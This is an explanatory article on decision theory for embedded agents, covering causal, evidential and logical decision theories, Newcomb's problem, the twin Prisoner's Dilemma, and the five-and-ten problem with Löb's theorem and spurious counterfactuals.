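# Decision theory for embedded agents: causal, evidential and logical consequences of a choice

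## An agent that is part of the world it acts on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. People and computer programs are *embedded agents*, meaning that they are physical parts of the world they reason about and act on. The usual model instead treats the agent as separate from the world, comparing its possible acts by the outcomes they would lead to there. Others can predict or copy an embedded agent, and it can reason about its own choice as one more fact about the world. For such an agent, it is unclear what should count as the consequences of an act. They might include only what the act causes, everything for which the act is evidence, or whatever follows if the agent's way of deciding yields that act. These three answers coincide in most everyday choices, but they differ when something else in the world, such as a predictor or a copy, matches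 the agent's choice without being an effect of it.

### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) drew the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may be unsure which one it is, but he can work out what each sequence of presses would produce in any of them. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

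Alexei is a *dualistic agent*, one that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a longer treatment by the same two authors, uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, as the standard example. On each turn, AIXI sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. It drops the programs that its observations contradict and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. All of these environments are computable but AIXI is not, so AIXI cannot occur inside any world it considers.

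Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, with no controller or screen between her and it. Her act is one of the events in that world, so she has no ready-made function that takes different acts as input and returns their outcomes. Bayesian reasoning ordinarily starts with many possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence refutes, but Emmy cannot store a complete description of even one, because the world is larger than she is.

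The world is so much larger than Emmy that it can contain things very like her. There might be a second robot with the same source code and the same experiences, or someone who can model Emmy well enough to predict what she will do. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one Emmy should act as though her decision controlled both robots, and they note that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". Finally, Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can study and alter her own workings as she would any other object's. She may even work out what she is going to do before she has chosen, which creates a further problem when she tries to compare her options. These complications overlap. For instance, a copy of Emmy elsewhere makes it impossible to say exactly where her outputs enter the world.

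### The probability of an outcome "if I act so"

The standard measure of an act is its *expected utility*. The agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each (a number for how much the agent values it) by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act, and adds up the products:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The agent then picks the act with the highest total. The probabilities are the agent's *credences*, its degrees of belief.

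An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the words "if act" are needed. A student reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he should not study. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when studying would raise it. To use some invented numbers, suppose a pass is worth 100 and a fail 0, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.5 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, against 50 for not studying.

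All sides accept this way of adding up, but they disagree about how to read P(outcome if act). One reading is the standard conditional probability P(outcome | act), defined as P(outcome and act) divided by P(act). To compute it, the agent *conditions* on the act, which means keeping only the possibilities in which the act occurs and looking at how often the outcome occurs among them. This works well for the student, but conditioning includes any evidence the act gives about the outcome, whether or not the act influences it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

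*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who may take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If someone learns that she took the $1, they can infer that she probably had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. So, conditional on her taking the $1, there is a fair chance that she did well out of it. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, with the situation as it actually is, she would be poorer. Both suppositions concern the same act, yet they assign different probabilities to what follows it. The paper quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who described rival decision theories as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about what is valuable.

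Alexei can ignore all this because his game already supplies an outcome for every sequence of button presses. Anyone who writes a decision problem for somebody else can, in a sense, ignore it too. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant point out that an author who can ask how different agents would fare in a problem has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". Emmy has to make that division from inside the world. She will perform only one of her possible acts, and she cannot observe the function from her acts to their outcomes.

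### Conditioning and intervention

A *causal graph* makes the two kinds of supposition precise. Each point in the graph is a variable, meaning anything that could turn out in more than one way, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives an example with three variables: the air pressure, the height of the mercury in a barometer, and whether there is a storm. When the pressure drops, the mercury falls, and a storm tends to follow soon afterwards. Arrows run from pressure to mercury and from pressure to storm, but there is no arrow between mercury and storm, which are correlated because they share a cause.

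Some made-up figures show what follows from this. Out of 100 days, let the pressure drop on 20, and let the mercury fall on exactly those days. Storms come on 16 of the 20, and on 4 of the other 80. Someone who looks at the barometer and sees that the mercury has fallen should condition on it:

P(storm | mercury falls) = 16/20 = 0.8

Now suppose that someone lowers the mercury by siphoning a little of it out of the tube. This is an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside the model and cuts its links to its own causes. On the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, one writes it do(mercury falls). The outside influence need not be a person's doing; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, any causal process that is suitably external to the system will serve. In the graph, the arrow from pressure to mercury disappears and everything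 else stays as it was. The level of the mercury now carries no information about the pressure, and the chance of a storm is what it would be on any day:

P(storm | do(mercury falls)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2

The gap between 0.8 and 0.2 comes entirely from the common cause, air pressure. If someone could lower the pressure itself, both calculations would give a 0.8 chance of a storm, because pressure has no causes in this graph and its correlation with storms comes entirely from its effect on them.

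An act can also be a variable in such a graph. Alexei's button presses are like the pressure. They come from outside the game, so no arrow within it leads to them, and conditioning on a press gives the same result as intervening on it. Emmy's acts have causes inside the world, such as her program and her past, and those causes may have other effects too. When they do, her act is like the mercury. Conditioning on it and intervening on it can give different probabilities, and she has to decide which to use in her sum. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the rival theories agree when the act causes everything that correlates with it.

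### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the two calculations diverge is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied the agent and forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. She has since gone away. The agent knows all of this.

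| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is correct with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, so the probability that the opaque box is full is R conditional on one-boxing and 1 − R conditional on two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares set R at 0.99, as do MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. To draw the problem with only causal arrows, MacDermott and colleagues add a variable for the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. Arrows lead from the predisposition to the choice and to the prediction, and the payoff depends on both the choice and the prediction. The graph has the same shape as the barometer graph, with the choice in place of the mercury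 and the prediction in place of the storm. Conditioning on the choice therefore changes the probability that the box is full, but intervening on the choice does not.

Newcomb's problem can arise without a near-infallible predictor like Nozick's, and without a prediction made in advance. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argued that the forecast could take place during the choice or after it, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Lewis also argued that nobody has to form a belief about the agent, provided that some process that could support a prediction controls the money. To measure how reliable the process must be, Lewis averaged the agent's two credences that it gets the choice right, one given that the agent takes the thousand and one given that the agent leaves it. If utility is proportional to money, the two conceptions of rational choice conflict once that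 average passes 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

A *Newcomb-like problem*, more generally, is any choice in which the act correlates with some state of the world that it does not cause.

### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. The table below shows the payoffs in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, with the agent's payoff first in each cell.

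| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $1,000 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do far better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the *twin* version, the players also reason in the same way, from the same considerations, and know it. They sit in separate rooms, and neither player's decision affects the other's. MacDermott and colleagues describe the players as programs with identical source code, and a player can find out what the code does in this situation only by deciding.

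The agent's payoffs in this table match those in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis held that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In his version, each prisoner may take a visible $1,000 or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. The partner's choice replaces the prediction. Lewis argued that the most obvious way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of that person in a replica of the situation. The replica could be physical or computational, but the most readily available one is another person in the same predicament. Since a predictive accuracy of about 0.5005 is enough, the partner need not be much like the agent. Lewis used this to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to teach anything, because Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in ordinary life. His answer requires that the players see some link between their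 choices, however weak. If they see none, they still face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but conditioning and intervening lead to the same choice.

### What each view counts

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should value an act by the outcomes it would cause. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should value an act by the outcomes one would expect on learning that the agent performs it. *Logical decision theory* is a family of views that includes Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* (FDT). On these views, the agent chooses the output of its decision computation and counts what follows from that output wherever the computation occurs, whether in its own head, a twin's head or a predictor's model.

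## Why an agent that can predict itself has trouble comparing its options

All three views need a value of P(outcome if act) for every act open to the agent, including the acts it will not perform. An embedded agent may already know which ones those are. Suppose that Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and has studied her own program closely enough to be certain that she will take the $10. If she weighs the $5 by conditioning on taking it, she has to compute

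P(gains $5 | takes $5) = P(gains $5 and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

Division by zero has no answer, so Emmy gets no expected utility for the $5 and has nothing to compare with the $10.

Standard probability theory makes self-prediction hard to avoid. An ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a given deterministic program outputs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent must know its own action if it knows its own source code. Real agents miss many of the logical consequences of their beliefs, but they may still work out what they will do.

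An undefined value is at least easy to notice. It is worse if the agent calculates a wrong value and then acts in a way that keeps it from discovering the error.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can happen to an agent that reasons by proof instead of probability. The agent A and the universe U are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's source code.

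```
A():  for a long time, look for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
      where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
      if one turns up with x > y, return 5
      if none does, return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

An agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives the amount it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, and takes the $10 if it finds none. If the search is long enough, it always finds a proof and the agent takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to end up with $10.

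Part of the reason is that, in classical logic, "p → q" is false only when p is true and q is false. If p is false, "p → q" is true whatever q is. So if the agent does not take the $10, both "A() = 10 → U() = 0" and "A() = 10 → U() = 10" are true.

The rest of the explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. One might expect such a system to be able to prove, of any sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for sentences that it can already prove. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is

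□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P.

Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search will then find a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5 as well, so "A() = 5 → U() = 5" is true.
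4. The agent does not return 10, so "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true because its "if" part is false.
5. Both halves of P are true. So if P is provable, P is true: □P → P.
6. This reasoning uses only logic and the text of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out too: □(□P → P).
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent proved that if it takes the $10 it gets $0, and this is true in the logician's sense of "if". But the conditional is true only because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it proved the conditional. Such a conditional is a *spurious counterfactual*, a claim about an untaken act that the agent can derive, or find credible, only because it does not take the act. The LessWrong entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* gives a similar case, in which someone who knows that she will go left can validly infer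 that going right would bring her −10, which gives her a reason to go left.

### How the order of the search matters

The argument seems to work equally well with the two bills swapped, which would have the agent take the $10. Several readers raised this in comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) on the forum LessWrong. Demski replied that the agent's source code breaks the symmetry, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a certain proof and takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. A commenter, Eigil Rischel, explained that the swapped argument would have to show that if the $10 is provably better, there is no proof that the $5 is better. That holds only if the formal system is consistent, and a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

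A fairer design would find a payoff for each act and take the act with the higher payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent like this. (UDT is updateless decision theory, an early logical decision theory.) For each act, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from the act. It does this using an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given sentence is provable.

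Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent records either an act's true payoff or whichever payoff it tested first. The true payoff is always provable. If a different payoff is provable too, the two together imply that the agent does not perform the act, and then every payoff is provable, including the one it tested first. For the choice between the two bills, with ties going to the $10, his main theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 is below $5 and also below the first payoff it tests for the $5. An agent that first tests $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill will therefore choose wrongly. If it first tests $10 for the $10 bill, it will choose correctly. The agent can make this mistake because it can work out which proof it would reach first if both existed.

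Looking for short proofs first works in the simple universe above, because there are short proofs of what each bill pays. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the spurious proof can be short too, and that it hardly grows when the universe becomes harder to predict. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a post that credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, explains why. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof of what the $10 is worth has to follow that calculation to the end, but the spurious proof can ignore it because it relies on the agent never taking the $10.

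In the same post, an agent receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and takes whichever act the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can still search for a proof that the worse act is best, and such a proof exists by the same argument from Löb's theorem. The proof is valid, so the agent accepts it, and doing so makes the conclusion true.

Extra thinking time does not help the agent in the five-and-ten problem, since a longer search only makes it more likely to find the spurious proof. Experience may not help either, because an agent that expects to get nothing for taking the $10 doesn't take it, and so never observes what it would have received.

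### A little uncertainty about oneself

No physical agent can be completely certain of its next act. Even if it knows its program perfectly, the hardware might fail. This suggests that P(act) is never exactly zero, so conditioning on an act always gives an answer.

An agent can calculate the expected utility conditional on an action it is almost sure it won't take, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that nothing guarantees the answer is reasonable. In their example, an agent is confident that it will take the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other bad consequences would follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10 to an agent in working order, that going right with damaged circuits is worth −100, and that the chance of damage is 0.001. Since the agent goes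 right only when damaged, the expected utility conditional on going right is −100, so it goes left. Its beliefs then stay accurate, because it goes right only when damaged, as it expected.

Intervening would leave the chance of damage at 0.001, so going right would be worth 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−100) = 9.89. But to calculate this, the agent needs a model in which its act is already a separate variable, and an agent that starts with only the world's source code has no such model.

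Uncertainty does not remove the proof-based difficulty either. If an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the argument from Löb's theorem can still apply in the case where it does face that problem.

### Playing chicken with the universe

A more drastic repair ensures that the agent can never prove what it won't do. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives a rule of this kind, which Slepnev developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks whether there is a proof that it will not perform some act. If there is, it performs that act immediately. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each act and takes the act with the highest payoff. This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

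In the five-and-ten problem, the universe's program is enough to prove that taking the $10 pays $10. Suppose the formal system also proved that taking the $10 pays $0. The universe cannot return both, so it would follow that the agent does not take the $10. But an agent that plays chicken responds to a proof of that by taking the $10, so the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it cannot prove that taking the $10 pays $0. The agent then finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10, and the chicken rule is never triggered.

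Slepnev also applied the rule to Newcomb's problem, using a universe program that runs the agent once to fill the opaque box and again to compute the reward. The agent proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it one-boxes. The same proof works for a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical players.

Something like this rule may be unavoidable for agents of this type. Benson-Tilsen showed that the only search order guaranteed to give his agent the best act, whatever the payoffs, is the one that tests the highest possible payoff first for every act. This amounts to playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it would not perform some act, it would assign that act the highest possible payoff and so choose it. In the LessWrong comments, Demski recommended a related method, which looks for the proof with the highest utility, but added that it fails on another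 puzzle, the Troll Bridge problem.

Benson-Tilsen was dissatisfied with the rule because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is hard to extend to probabilities, too. The obvious version has the agent immediately perform any act that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal, which is smaller than every positive real number.

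The agent also relies on an oracle that no ordinary program could replace. A real theorem prover finds some consequences of its axioms and misses others, and Garrabrant pointed out in the comments that this means the rule can be bypassed. The prover might derive "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever deriving "I take the $5". The rule would not apply to the longer sentence, but the agent could still use that sentence to complete the argument from Löb's theorem.

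Even with a perfect oracle, the rule can lead the agent to compare its options wrongly, which the rule is meant to prevent. In a variant of the problem, the $10 bill is worthless if there is a proof that the agent will not take it. There is no such proof, so the bill is good and the agent should take it. But the agent can show, again with Löb's theorem, that it would take the $10 only if there were a proof that it would not, in which case the rule would make it take the bill. It concludes that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it takes the $5.

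### Forced exploration

An agent could also learn what its acts lead to by trying them. Under *epsilon-exploration*, it performs a random act with a small probability ε and otherwise does what looks best. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 and see the result.

The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a separate case and ignore what it learned from exploring the rest of the time. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule closely related to playing chicken, in which the agent takes a different action if it becomes too sure which one it will take.

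A LessWrong commenter, Gurkenglas, proposed using even less randomness, with ε infinitesimal. The agent gives each bill some non-zero probability and looks for a proof of how its payoff depends on those probabilities. Suppose it "proved" that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0. It would then take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and expect 5 − 5ε. It would actually get 5 + 5ε on average, because the $10 does pay 10. Acting on the false valuation would not make it true, so Löb's theorem could not be used to prove it.

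Garrabrant replied that this was exploration, not uncertainty, since the agent takes the $10 with some probability. He then put the agent in a five-and-ten problem with a twin that has the same source code, where both get nothing if they choose differently. Under the proposal, the agent disregards any proof about its own act but can still use a proof about its twin's. The $10 looks better if the agent can prove that the twin does whatever it does, but worthless if it can also prove, by Löb's theorem, that the twin takes the $5. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting valuations takes the $5, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires. Gurkenglas answered that the twins' random bits might differ, so neither could prove that they would match, though this avoids the proof only by making the twins slightly less alike.

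Exploration also has practical drawbacks. Some acts are irreversible, and an agent that explores for long enough may shut itself off. Garrabrant considered an agent that almost never explores and instead learns from simulated worlds in which it explores. This works only if nothing else in the environment learns from those worlds. Otherwise, the agent might be punished in one world for what it did in another.

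But an agent can learn the wrong lesson from exploration even when exploring is safe. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that explores in this way applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it, and she is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code. She cannot foresee a random theft, and she may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. If, to use invented numbers, the job is worth 100 and the goods 50, the agent gets 150 when it steals while exploring and 100 when it works honestly. It learns that stealing is better. But if it then plans to steal routinely, the interviewer will foresee this and not hire it, so it will get 0.

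Acting at random is like siphoning mercury out of the barometer. It breaks the link between what the agent does and what kind of agent it is, and the interviewer responds to the kind of agent. Garrabrant remarked that a true source of randomness in effect lets an agent implement CDT. Whether that counts against exploration depends on whether the agent should consider the interviewer's prediction when deciding whether to steal, and the three views disagree about this.

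### People take the $10 without trouble

Konstantin Surkov objected, in a comment that LessWrong reposted, that the puzzle comes from describing the agent badly. People reason about themselves and still take the $10, and he asked which part of the human decision process could not be formalised.

Demski replied that a person can easily imagine taking the $5 if she separates herself from the world and thinks only of the external result. If she includes herself in what she imagines, she may reach absurd conclusions, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because she takes the $10 anyway. A formal agent can reason the same way but take the $5, and its absurd conclusions about taking the $10 then keep it from doing so.

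Another commenter, Ian Televan, objected that the program in the five-and-ten problem was never written to maximise anything. It was written to return 5 if it found a certain proof, and it did. He added that when he imagines acts he doesn't take, he is "selectively blind" to the details that would make them contradictory. Demski agreed that the program had not miscalculated, but argued that it was still a bad design and one that a programmer could easily adopt by accident; somebody had once seriously proposed something like it. Demski also agreed that people are selectively blind in this way, but said it is hard to specify what an agent should be blind to so that it reliably chooses well. Slepnev had described much the same problem in his 2011 post, where he wrote that nobody could say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one.

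The correct answer looks obvious to a reader, who sees the problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that this is an illusion, and that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent. They argue that the mystery would remain even then, because intelligent agents in the real world do something when they make decisions, and there is still no account of what it is. They use self-prediction because it exposes a gap in the theory even when everything about the world is known and the task is only to pick the larger sum of money, not because they worry that future machines will be paralysed by working out their own acts.

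The objection is right that this particular agent is badly built, and a better one can be built to reason about another agent instead. Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about FDT, asks why an agent should have to suppose something mathematically impossible about its own program. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, which is possible because some agents do choose it. Benson-Tilsen considered a similar change, in which the agent asks what payoff other programs would get for performing each act. When the payoff depends only on the act, this gives the right values and no spurious proofs. He did not adopt it because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, and such an agent has to reason about what follows from its own program's output rather than another program's.

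## The causal view counts only what the act brings about

A causal decision theorist compares acts by what each would bring about and holds everything else fixed. When Emmy considers the $5 bill, she asks what taking it would get her and ignores what it would reveal about her program. In Newcomb's problem, she ignores what her choice would reveal about the opaque box. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the theory may appeal most because choosing an act for any reason other than its effects seems bizarre.

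### Counterfactuals, dependency hypotheses and interventions

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, began with the thought that a person facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. They called statements of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen" counterfactuals. The agent's credences in these statements become the weights in the sum:

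U(act) = Σ P(if I did the act, the outcome would follow) × V(outcome)

V measures how much the agent values the outcome. Someone who has credence c that the opaque box is full also has credence c in both "if I took only the opaque box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000".

This formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome an act would lead to. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. The bettor loses either $99 or $100. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if she took the bet. Then it is false that the coin would land heads if she bet, and also false that it would land tails. Each counterfactual gets a credence of zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as declining it.

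Lewis, who doubted that such facts always exist, gave a more general version in 1981. It uses *dependency hypotheses*, each of which is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. A dependency hypothesis K can give the chance of each outcome instead of naming one outcome. The value of an act is

U(act) = Σ P(K) × V(act and K)

If the hypothesis for the coin is that taking the bet would give an even chance of losing $99 or $100, the bet's value is −$99.50, which is correct. Newcomb's problem has two hypotheses, one for a full box and one for an empty box, and each specifies the payoff of both acts.

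The weight P(K) is the agent's credence in K without supposing that it performs any particular act. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) quotes a passage in which Lewis called this essential. If the agent used P(K | act) instead, the sum would become the ordinary conditional expectation that an evidential decision theorist uses to value an act.

A third version uses a causal graph. The agent sets its act by intervention, conditions on whatever it has observed, and works out the expected utility:

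U(act) = E[utility | do(act), observations]

These versions have different starting points. Gibbard and Harper take counterfactuals as basic. Lewis starts with dependency hypotheses, which he identifies with sets of counterfactuals about chances. The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses the same sum as Lewis but wants to avoid unexplained counterfactuals, so each of his hypotheses describes the causally relevant factors that the agent cannot influence when it chooses. Someone who works with interventions takes the causal graph as given and derives the counterfactuals from it.

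Lewis suggested that the versions of causal decision theory "have more in common than meets the eye", and Gallow proves that several of them give the same values under fairly mild assumptions. For example, Gibbard and Harper's sum equals Lewis's if each act has a definite outcome and the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about.

Gibbard and Harper also need the same restriction on what "would" means. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone who insists on eight hours of sleep. She might truly say that if she had got up at six, she would have gone to bed at ten, reasoning backwards from an event to its cause. The paper questions whether ordinary English rules out the same reading of "if I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it". On that reading, Gibbard and Harper's formula could favour one-boxing. The paper accepts that they can stipulate a reading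 that doesn't run backwards, and causal theorists do so.

### Two boxes at any credence

Let c be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, the two acts have these values:

One box: c × $1,000,000

Two boxes: c × $1,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000 = c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

| Credence that the box is full | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
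| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one in every row. As the agent leans towards taking both, it may become more confident that the opaque box is empty. This lowers the expected value of both acts by the same amount, so the decision stays the same. The predictor's accuracy affects how much the agent expects to win but not which act it prefers.

The agent can reach the same answer without probabilities. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning it is better in every state. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box but may not speak. The agent knows this friend would advise taking both boxes in either case.

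The student who decided not to study was wrong to rely on dominance, because studying affects whether he passes. The causal theorist therefore applies dominance only to states the act does not influence, such as the contents of a box someone filled earlier.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma has the same arithmetic. If c is the agent's credence that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth c × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more. MacDermott and colleagues draw the shared source code as a common cause of both players' policies. An intervention that changes the result of compiling the code in one player's machine leaves the other player's policy unchanged. So the causal theorist and the twin both defect, and each gets $1,000 when mutual cooperation would have given each $1,000,000. Critics ask why causal choosers aren't rich if they are so rational. A causal theorist can answer that neither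 player could have done better given what the other did.

### The untaken act keeps its consequences

Intervention also gives an answer to the puzzle about self-prediction. Suppose again that Emmy is certain she will take the $10. The probability of gaining $5 conditional on taking the $5 bill is 0/0. But if she intervenes on her act, she removes whatever makes her take the $10 and keeps the rule that connects a bill with its payoff:

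P(gains $5 | do(takes $5)) = 1

The $5 bill is worth 5 and the $10 bill is worth 10, however sure the agent is of its choice. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent certain that it will two-box has a credence of 0.01 that the opaque box is full. It can still value one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

This works because the causal model specifies the rule from acts to payoffs separately. The agent could not recover that rule from its probabilities alone, since they don't determine what follows an act of probability zero. Similarly, Gibbard and Harper's version works because an agent can be confident of a conditional about an act it is sure it won't perform. But in Lewis's version, as Gallow sets it out, V(act and K) is itself an average conditional on the act and K, so it is undefined when the act has probability zero, unless the value of each outcome is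 fixed separately.

Causal decision theory gives sensible values for acts the agent doesn't take if the agent already has a causal model. In the five-and-ten problem, a causal theorist can tell the agent to ignore the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, but that advice does not tell the agent how to find the right causal graph from the source code.

### The cut happens only in the model

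When someone siphons mercury out of a barometer, an outside influence overrides the air pressure. No outside influence overrides Emmy's program when she chooses. The program produces her act, as it always does, and the predictor has studied that program. To work out what one-boxing would be worth when her program will two-box, she has to imagine an act that her program doesn't produce.

MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that could measure the effects CDT needs to know. An experimenter would find agents similar to the decision-maker who face the same problem, assign them acts at random, and record the results. The experimenter has to be outside the system, because a predictor that could foresee the assignments would fill the boxes to match, and the experiment would no longer measure the effect of the act alone. An embedded agent's own choice is the kind of event a predictor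 can foresee.

The complaint is harder to dismiss in the twin case. If Emmy intervenes on her own act and holds the twin's fixed, she has to consider a case where the same program, given the same input, returns "cooperate" in her room and "defect" in the other. She knows this can't happen unless one of the machines breaks.

A causal theorist can reply that anyone who compares acts has to suppose some that will not occur, and that an intervention only specifies what to hold fixed while doing so. The cut it makes between the act and its causes is not a prediction. Skyrms's formulation does not need a cut. The agent lists the ways that factors outside its influence might be, weights them by its credences, and considers what each act would lead to in each case. All this is compatible with the agent being a deterministic machine. The predictor filled the box yesterday, and Emmy cannot affect that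 now, even though she is part of the physical world.

This answers the charge that CDT rests on false physics, but it doesn't settle what Emmy should count as outside her influence. If influence means physical causation, the predictor's act is outside it. But the predictor may have worked out what Emmy's program returns, and Emmy is now settling what it returns. The causal theorist treats the prediction and Emmy's choice as separate events, one past and one present, with a common cause. That follows from reading "would" causally, but an opponent can accept that reading and still ask why an agent should choose by it.

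### Moving the decision to before the prediction

Some philosophers accept the causal standard but argue that it favours one-boxing. Spohn argues this in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2011) using what he calls *reflexive* decision models. Like ordinary models, these represent a choice among acts, but they also represent how the agent's decision situation, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions, causes the act.

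This could help in the graph of Newcomb's problem where a predisposition causes both the choice and the prediction. If the agent could set its predisposition and the predictor were 99% accurate, the one-boxing predisposition would be worth $990,000 on average and the two-boxing one $11,000. The difference would be a causal effect of the predisposition. Spohn applies the same approach to the toxin puzzle, in which someone wins a large prize for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day, whether or not she drinks it. There, too, the reward depends on a state that comes before the act.

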